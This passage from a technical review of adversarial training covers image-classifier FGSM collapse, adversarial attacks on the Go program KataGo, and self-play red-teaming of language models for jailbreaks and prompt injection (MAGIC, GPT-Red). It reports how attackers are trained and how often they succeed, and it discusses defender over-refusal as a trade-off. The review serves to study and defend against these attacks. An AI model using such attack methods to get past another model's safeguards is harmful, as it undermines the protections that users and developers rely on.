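$$\delta_i = r\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \lVert g\rVert_q = \Big(\sum_i |g_i|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1 the attack is FGSM, and with q = 2 each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient. The method chooses q separately for each image and raises it when the gradient is concentrated. No fixed q did as well. Training collapsed with values near 1. Values near 2 prevented the collapse, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20–40%.

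This remedy trains on smaller changes than FGSM does, because no pixel value moves further than it would under FGSM and most move less. It still helped a great deal on ImageNet with a limit of 6/255, where it raised accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts from 0.08% with FGSM training to 19.8%. With a limit of 2/255, FGSM training didn't collapse and did slightly better than the remedy, with 38.2% against 37.9%.

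The adaptive attack adds about 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a network trained with a version of it had 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That version also used a noisy start and a term that keeps the network's predictions consistent, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the choice of q alone.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in training data that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. They propose that FGSM's changes come to include a faint pattern for each class, which the network uses to predict the label. To test this, they estimated the average FGSM change for each class and penalised the network when individual changes resembled that average. With changes limited to 16/255, the penalty raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 0.0% to 14.8% for a one-step method with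 a random start. Penalising weights far from their layer's average raised it to 15.7%. One epoch of training on unaltered images also restored robustness, but the collapse tended to recur.

They suspect that the outlying weights form most of the shortcut. Pan's results suggest that the change is more widespread. Pan restored the earlier values of the parts of a collapsed network that had changed most, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It had been 40.9% before the collapse.

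Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. In one run, this threshold gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A ten-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had deteriorated too, and final accuracy was 7.9%. The method relies on a stronger attack to decide when to reset, but running that attack on so few images once per epoch takes little computation.

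The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts as well. Pan combines it with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without resets, but all four stayed robust with them. One of the collapsed runs shows a limit of the method. Its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images stayed at 59% to the end, so the reset would not have triggered, even though its AutoAttack accuracy on the test images was 7.6%.

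The table compares several remedies under the benchmark's protocol. The second and third columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 |
| N-FGSM: more noise before the step | 47.8% | 24.9% | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI: starts from earlier attacks | 49.9% | 26.3% | 44 |
| LIET: removes label information | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 |
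| NuAT: limits output shifts across a batch | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 63 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 116 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy never fell far enough to trigger a reset, so that score reflects only Pan's loss.

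FGSM-PGI, LIET and NuAT are based on different ideas but score within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10, so a remedy's success is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The explanations may also describe different parts of the same event, since a network's loss can bend sharply and its gradients can become concentrated while its weights drift in a direction that hardly changes the training loss.

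### How many attack steps does training need?

When both use averaged weights, the best published one-step methods score within half a point of multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 and take about 40% of the training time. The benchmark lists LIET, a one-step method, at 50.0% and PGD at 44.3%, but only the LIET score includes weight averaging, which raises PGD's score by six points and adds almost no training time. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET scored 19.9% and PGD with averaged weights 19.8%. A paper by You and Lee found a similar match on CIFAR-10 under a different protocol, with FGSM-PGI reaching 48.4% in 0.9 hours and ten-step PGD reaching 48.3% in 2.3 hours.

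Multi-step training is more reliable than some one-step methods. NuAT had the best score of the published one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. PGD with averaged weights had a standard deviation below 0.2 points on all three datasets, but LIET, a one-step method, was just as consistent.

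These comparisons change more than the number of steps. *TAET* (2025) varied the number of steps on data in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Raising it from five to ten increased AutoAttack accuracy from 19.8% to 31.2% and the time per epoch from 54 to 85 seconds. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps, which took 208 seconds per epoch, while 40 steps took 270 seconds and brought no further gain. *TAET* recommends ten steps as a compromise, though the best number may differ for other data and step sizes.

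At test time, adding steps to the same attack also stops helping the attacker. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and averaged weights, accuracy was 55.1% under ten steps of PGD, 54.3% under 20 and 54.2% under 50. AutoAttack, which uses a different kind of search, found more successful attacks and lowered accuracy to 50.5%.

Results from You and Lee suggest that improving the defender's loss doesn't always make up for a poor attack. A penalty that helped other one-step methods lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.3% to 38.5% for models trained using FGSM with a random start. They suspect that the penalty smoothed the loss around uninformative attacks.

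### A cycle that a stronger attack can't stop

For the linear classifiers that Balcan and colleagues studied, a formula gives the exact best attack. If the weights are w and the label y is +1 or −1, the attacker changes the features by

$$\delta = -y\,r\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

The oracle error is zero, so more attack steps can't stop the cycle described earlier.

Consider one feature that averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and let the attacker shift it by up to 0.3. The second class always mirrors the first, so we need to follow only class +1:

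1. The defender gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.3, and its average becomes −0.2.
2. The defender retrains on these data and gives the feature a negative weight.
3. The attacker now raises the feature by 0.3, and its average becomes 0.4.
4. The defender retrains, gives the feature a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

Balcan and colleagues proved that a feature's weight can't keep the same sign two rounds in a row if the feature's average is no larger than the attacker's limit. Their proof that the classifier never settles requires the conditions given earlier and a limit more than twice the average of each such feature.

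The size of the swings is easy to calculate in a simple case. Their loss is $\max(0, 1 - y\,w x)$ plus a penalty on large weights, here w²/2. As long as the first part stays positive for every example, the average loss on data with attacked average m is

$$1 - mw + \tfrac12 w^2$$

which is lowest at w = m. The weight therefore alternates between −0.2 and 0.4. If the attacker may respond to the new weight, the worst-case loss is

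$$f(w) = 1 - 0.1\,w + 0.3\,|w| + \tfrac12 w^2$$

This is 1.10 at w = −0.2 and 1.16 at w = 0.4, but 1 at w = 0, so each full retraining leaves the defender worse off than if it had ignored the feature.

What Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training minimises f directly. It puts the formula for the attack into the loss before choosing the weights:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + r\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

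The defender now takes into account that changing the sign of a weight also reverses the attack. In the example, moving w away from zero in either direction raises the loss, so the defender drops the feature. It keeps features that the attacker can't reverse. A feature with an average of 0.5 still averages 0.2 after the attack, and its best weight is 0.2.

Smaller defender steps reduce the problem without the formula. If the defender moves only a tenth of the way towards the retrained weight each round, then

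$$w' = 0.9\,w + 0.1\,m$$

where m is −0.2 when w is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. Once the weight has crossed zero, it stays between −0.02 and 0.04, a tenth of the original swing. This probably explains why extra defender steps made the classifier of handwritten zeros and ones less robust.

In an artificial test, Balcan and colleagues combined one feature that identifies the class 70% of the time with about 2,000 weak features that the attacker can reverse. A classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training got every unaltered example right and every attacked one wrong. One trained with the optimal method got 70% right in both cases, since it relied mainly on the one feature the attacker couldn't reverse. Using the optimal method on a deep network would require a formula for the best attack, which nobody has.

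## Does repeating attack and defence exhaust the attacks? Evidence from Go

Go is a good test of whether repeated attack and defence exhausts the attacks. The game is zero-sum, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. At 4,096 visits per move (visits measure the amount of search), it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it learned to win. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

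The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Papers call this the cyclic attack, which refers to the ring and not to cycles in training. Against KataGo without the patch, this attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 10% to 14% of KataGo's own training, depending on the estimate. The attacker loses to amateurs, but a human expert learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

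### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for nine rounds, starting from KataGo and the ring attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary Go skills. Once its win rate levelled off, they froze the defender and trained the attacker further, until it won most games at a chosen search level or used up its compute budget. The search level and budget varied between rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no consistent stopping rule.

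The defender played against only the newest attacker, but its training data still included games from every earlier round. Its training therefore had some of the memory of past opponents that fictitious play has and alternating best responses lack.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though rarely 100%. The ninth defender beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained against that defender, beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

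Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the first eight defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings. It still developed a new form of ring attack, and won 81% of games against the ninth defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original attacker and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that a successful attack had become harder to find. They don't show that the ninth defender is safe when it searches more, because the ninth attacker regularly beat it at 65,536 visits after training against opponents that used at most 512.

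The defender lost some ordinary strength as it became more robust. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the ninth defender, which was still far stronger than any human.

### Where the computation went

Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders:

| Round | Defender, GPU-days | Attacker, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
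|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training attackers takes little compute compared with building a superhuman Go program from scratch, but it accounts for most of the compute in another round of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth attacker used 26% of the defender's compute. That figure compares 7,337 GPU-days for the original attacker and all nine rounds of attack with 28,296 for the defender. The defender's total includes 21,681 for the original KataGo and about 6,300 for the attackers the defender trained against. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's compute, but its 1,401 GPU-days were about five times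 what all nine defence steps took.

From round six, Tseng and colleagues limited most attackers to about 250 million training steps, and they doubted whether defenders learned much from training against such weak attackers. In Go, longer attacker training reduced the oracle error much less steadily than the earlier calculation for dividing a fixed budget assumed. The original ring attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply.

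Attackers five, six and eight did badly against their defenders even at 16 visits. The ninth attacker later beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits, which showed that the search for an attack had got stuck in round eight and that the eighth defender was not robust. A developer who stopped after round eight could have concluded that it was. The amount by which the ninth attacker outperformed the eighth against the eighth defender is a lower bound on the eighth attacker's oracle error.

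Tseng and colleagues think the weak attackers probably got stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that worked somewhat. Attackers six and eight also had short training runs, but attacker five trained for 862 GPU-days, so a small compute budget can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also say these defenders may have taken longer to attack, even if they were no safer in the end.

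The order of training mattered too. The fourth attacker made little progress when its opponent jumped to 64 visits, and did better after the researchers restarted it with the opponent at four visits. They suspect that starting at four visits would have saved 420 of the attacker's 1,195 GPU-days.

### Is the training cycling?

With at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers did much better against older defenders than against newer ones. So training didn't cycle as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where later defenders start losing again to attackers that earlier defenders had learned to beat.

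However, three of the players form a cycle, in which the original attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the ninth defender, and the ninth defender beats the original attacker. The defender's memory of old games probably helped keep training from going around such a cycle.

All nine attackers used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. The group inside was small in round one, very large in round two and small again in rounds four to six. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can answer every variation by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. The defenders learned to handle each variation without learning this general rule.

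Both sides therefore made progress, but the defender never covered every possible attack. The same thing happens in the bigger-number game, even with exact best responses, so we can't infer from nine rounds of progress how many more the defender would need. The best known attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97% against the original KataGo to 59% against the ninth defender, which is somewhat encouraging, but both numbers are only lower bounds on what the best possible attacker could achieve.

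### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer had already tried a simpler defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version using only 32 visits. Researchers then retrained the attacker against successive versions of KataGo:

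| KataGo version | Retrained attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings in the December 2023 version. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

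In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December version. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker's fell from 91% to zero. But training the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days produced the new ring attack that won 75% of games. The ring attack on the December version had taken 1,098 GPU-days from the same starting point, so the added positions didn't visibly increase the compute needed for the next attack. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slower training schedule and chance, rather than to the May version being easier to attack.

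They report that retraining brought the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92% with 8% of the compute used for the defence, but they don't give the search level for the 92%. The 8% matches the ratio of about 1,450 GPU-days of retraining the attacker to about 18,400 of training KataGo after the hand-made positions were introduced. Most of KataGo's training in that period was ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of the training went to games from hand-made positions, those games took about 55 GPU-days. As in the nine-round experiment, learning to resist known attacks took far less computation than finding new ones.

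### Simulated robots and newer defences

Researchers had seen the same pattern earlier in simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. Their attacker won 86% of games by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over without being touched. When they hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games.

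Training the runner against this attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first one had. They used a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its way, and they also beat the original runner. One version of the runner lost its ability to play against normal opponents. Mixing normal opponents into its training helped, but normal opponents still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues were nevertheless hopeful about repeating the process, because the new attackers could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

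Training a defender against many attackers at once means new attackers must train for longer to beat it, but it can take a lot of compute. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in laser tag and a simple pushing game. In laser tag, a new attacker needed almost twice as many training steps to beat a defender trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. Training the defender and its opponents took 81 times the compute of self-play, and attackers that trained for longer still won on average. In the pushing game, two opponents helped about as much as 16, perhaps because the game has only a few basic strategies. The number of opponents a defender needs may therefore depend more on the variety of strategies than on the size of the game.

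Some newer work changes the defender's network or the attacker's objective instead of adding rounds. One suspected cause of the ring weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. A retrained ring attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

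Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat their combined network 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. This doesn't show that the combined network is robust, because they didn't train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's defenders had also resisted old attackers before losing to new ones.

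*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, argues that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, leaving the controller overfitted to a weak opponent. The paper instead gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Proposals for finding more attacks

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding attacks took most of the compute, so they propose two ways to search with less compute, though they tested neither in Go. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker describes a kind of situation in which the system would fail and doesn't have to produce a concrete example. Latent adversarial training alters the network's internal activations instead of its input.

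*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID, another method that takes little compute. It searches for game situations where a player fails, without training an attacker or computing gradients. Finding a position where KataGo blunders is easier than finding a strategy that reaches that position from the start of a game, but developers could train on such positions directly, as KataGo's developer did with the hand-written ones.

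Tseng and colleagues also suggest PSRO, which might find strategies like the ring attack automatically, and DeepNash, a regularised self-play method that has been used to learn Stratego. PSRO would still require training a new response every round, which is the main use of compute. The nine attackers took an average of 568 GPU-days each. At that rate, 100 rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days for the attackers alone, more than two and a half times what it took to train the original KataGo. It is unknown whether DeepNash would find the ring attack.

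The last proposal is to keep updating the defender while attackers train against it. All the attackers described here trained against frozen opponents, so a changing defender could make their task much harder. Updating would help less for a program like KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and train against it for as long as they like.

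## Does a larger attacker budget carry over to the defender? Evidence from language models

In Go, attackers can only make legal moves, whereas an attacker can send a language model almost any text. The rules of Go also determine who has won, but another model usually has to judge whether an attack on a language model worked. Developers still alternate between attacking a model and retraining it, and several recent papers train the attacker as well as the defender. Training the attacker takes a lot of computation, so it matters whether stronger attackers lead to more robust defenders.

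### The game and its rewards

Most of this work deals with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override a higher-priority one, often placed in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker.

In a single exchange, the attacker moves first, and the defender sees the prompt before responding. Over a longer period, the order reverses, because developers fix the defender's weights before release and attackers can then try prompts on the defender.

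*MAGIC* uses separate models for attacker and defender. The defender gets 1 point for a safe response and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains or loses half a point depending on whether it was right to refuse:

| Original request | Defender's response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Gives a safe answer | 1.5 |
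| Harmless | Refuses | 0.5 |

Half of the requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages 1.0, two thirds of the maximum. Excessive refusal therefore lowers its score much less than harmful answers do.

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's reward, plus a bonus f(a) for correct formatting. The rewards don't add up to zero, but the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with payoff u(a,d) + f(a). The defender can't influence the bonus, so subtracting it from the defender's reward wouldn't change which defence is best against a given attack.

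Other reward schemes depart further from zero-sum. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the attacker for a successful injection and the defender for resisting it and finishing its original task. If the injection fails but distracts the defender from its task, neither player succeeds.

### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

By Liu and colleagues' theorem, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero at equilibrium. They conclude that every response is safe, because in their theory an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. *MAGIC* objects that the theorem protects only the average score if the defender picks its responses at random. Suppose the defender responds unsafely with probability p and otherwise gives a safe answer worth s. The theorem then requires only that

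$$-p + (1-p)\,s \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le \frac{s}{1+s}$$

Suppose safe answers to a prompt are worth 1, but the defender responds unsafely half the time. This can happen at equilibrium only if the attacker never sends that prompt, since the defender then gains nothing by improving its answers.

*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give a highest-scoring response to every prompt. Since refusing scores at least 0, none of its responses can score below 0. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. It shows that such a defender is safe, but not that training against an attacker will produce one. Training gives the defender feedback only on the prompts it receives, so the attacker would have to try every kind of prompt on which the defender might fail.

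Real attackers are more restricted. Liu and colleagues constrain the players with rules, such as keeping a request's original intent, and argue that their theorem still holds against every permitted attacker. But their proof relies on an attacker who always sends the same harmful prompt and a defender who refuses everything. The constraints exclude both, because attackers must still be able to write harmless prompts and defenders mustn't refuse them. A revised proof could probably use players who change their behaviour only on harmful requests.

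Neither paper proves that training converges, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't guarantee it. *MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender in turn, for 15 updates each. It tested saved attackers against saved defenders. When the results eventually levelled off, it interpreted this as an equilibrium, but they would also level off if the attacker had stopped finding weaknesses.

Another test in the same paper suggests this may have happened. The trained attacker and an untrained one each rewrote 600 harmful requests once. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 37.3% to 58.0% against an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 24.7% to 31.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But against the defender it had trained with, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained one. The difference is only nine requests, but training apparently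 gave the attacker no advantage in finding that defender's remaining weaknesses.

Both theorems also define "safe" by the reward model's score. *MAGIC* compared its reward model with GPT-4o on one set of responses. The two models classified similar shares as harmful, 24.1% and 25.6%, but the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 from the reward model and 0.49 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o apparently assigned some harm to many responses that the reward model rated safe.

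Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had only learned the quirks of its judge. They trained a second version with a different judge, then scored both with the first judge. The second version did better on 8 of 11 measures, which is good evidence against that explanation, although the two judges could share blind spots.

### Freezing the attacker

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts. In both cases, the defender also trained on ordinary helpful answers. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced harmful responses on four benchmarks, first for fixed prompts and then for self-play.

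| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 30.0 / 24.5 | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 19.3 / 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.2 / 17.9 | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 15.9 / 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 12.2 / 8.0 | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 8.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.2 / 9.4 | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 13.7 / 14.4 |

Self-play did better on the first two benchmarks for every model, but made little difference on the other two. Its largest gains were on WildJailbreak, a different part of which supplied the training requests. Without the extra training on helpful answers, self-play did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. However, that version was a worse assistant. The 14B model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 36.9 to 21.0.

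The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker. The fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests, so part of the benefit may come from seeing any rewritten prompts at all. Self-play also used 50% more training examples and took 44–48% longer.

*MAGIC* made a cleaner comparison by using the same pretrained attacker in both cases and freezing it in one. Here the frozen attacker produced the defender with the lower attack success rate:

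| Model | Attacker | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered, adversarial wording | Harmless requests answered, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | No safety training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| | Frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| | Trained | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | No safety training | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| | Frozen | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| | Trained | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

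"No safety training" here means none beyond what the original model had received. The defender facing the frozen attacker gained much of its robustness by refusing more requests, including some it should have answered.

Training the attacker improved the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, even though it didn't minimise attack success. Choosing at random between the original Qwen model and the defender trained against the frozen attacker would also give a less cautious defender, but a weaker one. Using the original 68% of the time would match the full method's 96.8% on harmless requests with adversarial wording, but 52% of attacks would succeed instead of 19.8%. The same calculation for Llama gives 59% instead of 28.1%.

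The attacker's starting ability mattered in a similar way. When the Qwen attacker began reinforcement learning without first training on examples of attacks, only 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the resulting defender. But that defender answered just 87.6% of the harmless requests with adversarial wording.

*MAGIC* also retested the 7B Qwen defender that Liu and colleagues had released. In conversations of up to three turns, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model, 50.4% against Liu and colleagues' defender and 43.0% against *MAGIC*'s own. In another test, with GPT-4o as judge, the strongest automated attack succeeded 75.0% of the time against the original model, 66.9% against Liu and colleagues' defender and 54.7% against *MAGIC*'s. A competing group ran this retest, but both defenders clearly remained vulnerable to attackers that adapt.

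The variety of attacks also seems to matter. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker without giving it any known attack templates. A defender trained on the attacker's successful attacks cut the average severity of harmful responses by 43.2% across five other families of attack. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family didn't generalise in this way.

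The improvement in *CHASE* was uneven. Severity fell by 20–28% against an attack that revises its prompts after each refusal, but rose from 0.040 to 0.115 for translated prompts on one benchmark. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

### Why attackers settle on a few strategies

An attacker trained against one fixed defender gains nothing by varying its attacks, since some single attack is always a best response. Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attacks by sorting about 250 of them into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, whereas the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8%. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the fixed defender and 4.6 for self-play.

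Attacks can lose variety even when the defender learns too. Wallace and colleagues found in preliminary runs that self-play with a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow class of strategies. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also saw diversity collapse when they updated attacker and defender in alternation. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attacks for the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Two published techniques for preserving variety didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, which may partly explain their better result.

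Wallace and colleagues' remedy is to train the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment, the attacker faced nine frozen defenders. Attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to search for each defender's particular weaknesses. The experiment measured the variety of attacks, not any benefit to a defender.

In PSRO, the attacker must choose an attack that does well on average against the whole mixture of defenders. Here it can query the defender drawn from the population and adapt to it, so it learns something like ApproxED's response function, which takes a defender and returns an attack. A good response function should remain useful as the defender changes.

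Sharing one model between the two players can weaken the attacker more directly. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model to play both sides, it refused to write the attack in 25.3% of cases, compared with less than 0.11% for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too often. The defender still improved, but when the players share a model, making the defender more cautious can also make the attacker less effective.

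### GPT-Red's controlled experiments

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, mainly to find prompt injections. In each training game, it can try attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. Automatic checks reject attacks that change things a real attacker couldn't control. Both models then learn from the outcome.

Wallace and colleagues first tested the method in smaller experiments, where a GPT-5-series model had to follow its instructions despite an attacker's message. They trained defenders against three attackers:

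1. a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them;
2. the same kind of frozen model with permission to query the defender;
3. an attacker that learned through self-play.

The defenders facing the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is the most direct evidence here that a larger attacker budget can make the defender more robust. But training the attacker took extra computation, and the experiment doesn't show whether using it for more queries or a larger defender would have helped more.

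In a separate experiment with a frozen attacker, revising an attack after each reply worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

Attackers saved later in self-play almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, including old ones. As in Go, this suggests that training wasn't simply cycling. Attackers trained against a fixed opponent became good at beating that opponent but did worse against others.

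### How robust did GPT-Red make GPT-5.6?

OpenAI trained the full GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run of its kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that in a reconstruction of a public contest, the finished attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers.

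OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The following results are product evaluations by the company:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Held-out exercise with GPT-Red as attacker | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks placed directly in the conversation | 0.05% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
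| One difficult class of attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row looks much worse than the others partly because OpenAI made that test harder. It trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. It also withheld some datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. Grading errors keep every model below 100% on some tests. Still, the range from just over 50% to 89% is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% failure rate on attacks from the model that supplied the training data.

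These evaluations show that GPT-5.6 is more robust than its predecessors, but not how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train some of the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and is no more likely to refuse legitimate requests, so it seems to have avoided the over-refusal caused by *MAGIC*'s frozen attacker.

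OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. This figure measures the effort put into testing. Without a comparison at a smaller budget, we can't tell how much the extra computation improved robustness.

GPT-Red trained through self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used its attacks for GPT-5.6 only after that training ended. In the exercise where fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its weights came from training against older models. In Go, defenders that beat existing attackers often lost once researchers trained those attackers further against them. The corresponding test for GPT-5.6 would be to continue training GPT-Red against it.

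## How can a robust defender be told from a weak attacker?

If further training of GPT-Red failed to produce successful attacks on GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 might be robust, or the training might have been too short or got stuck. All tests of large defenders have this problem, because an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

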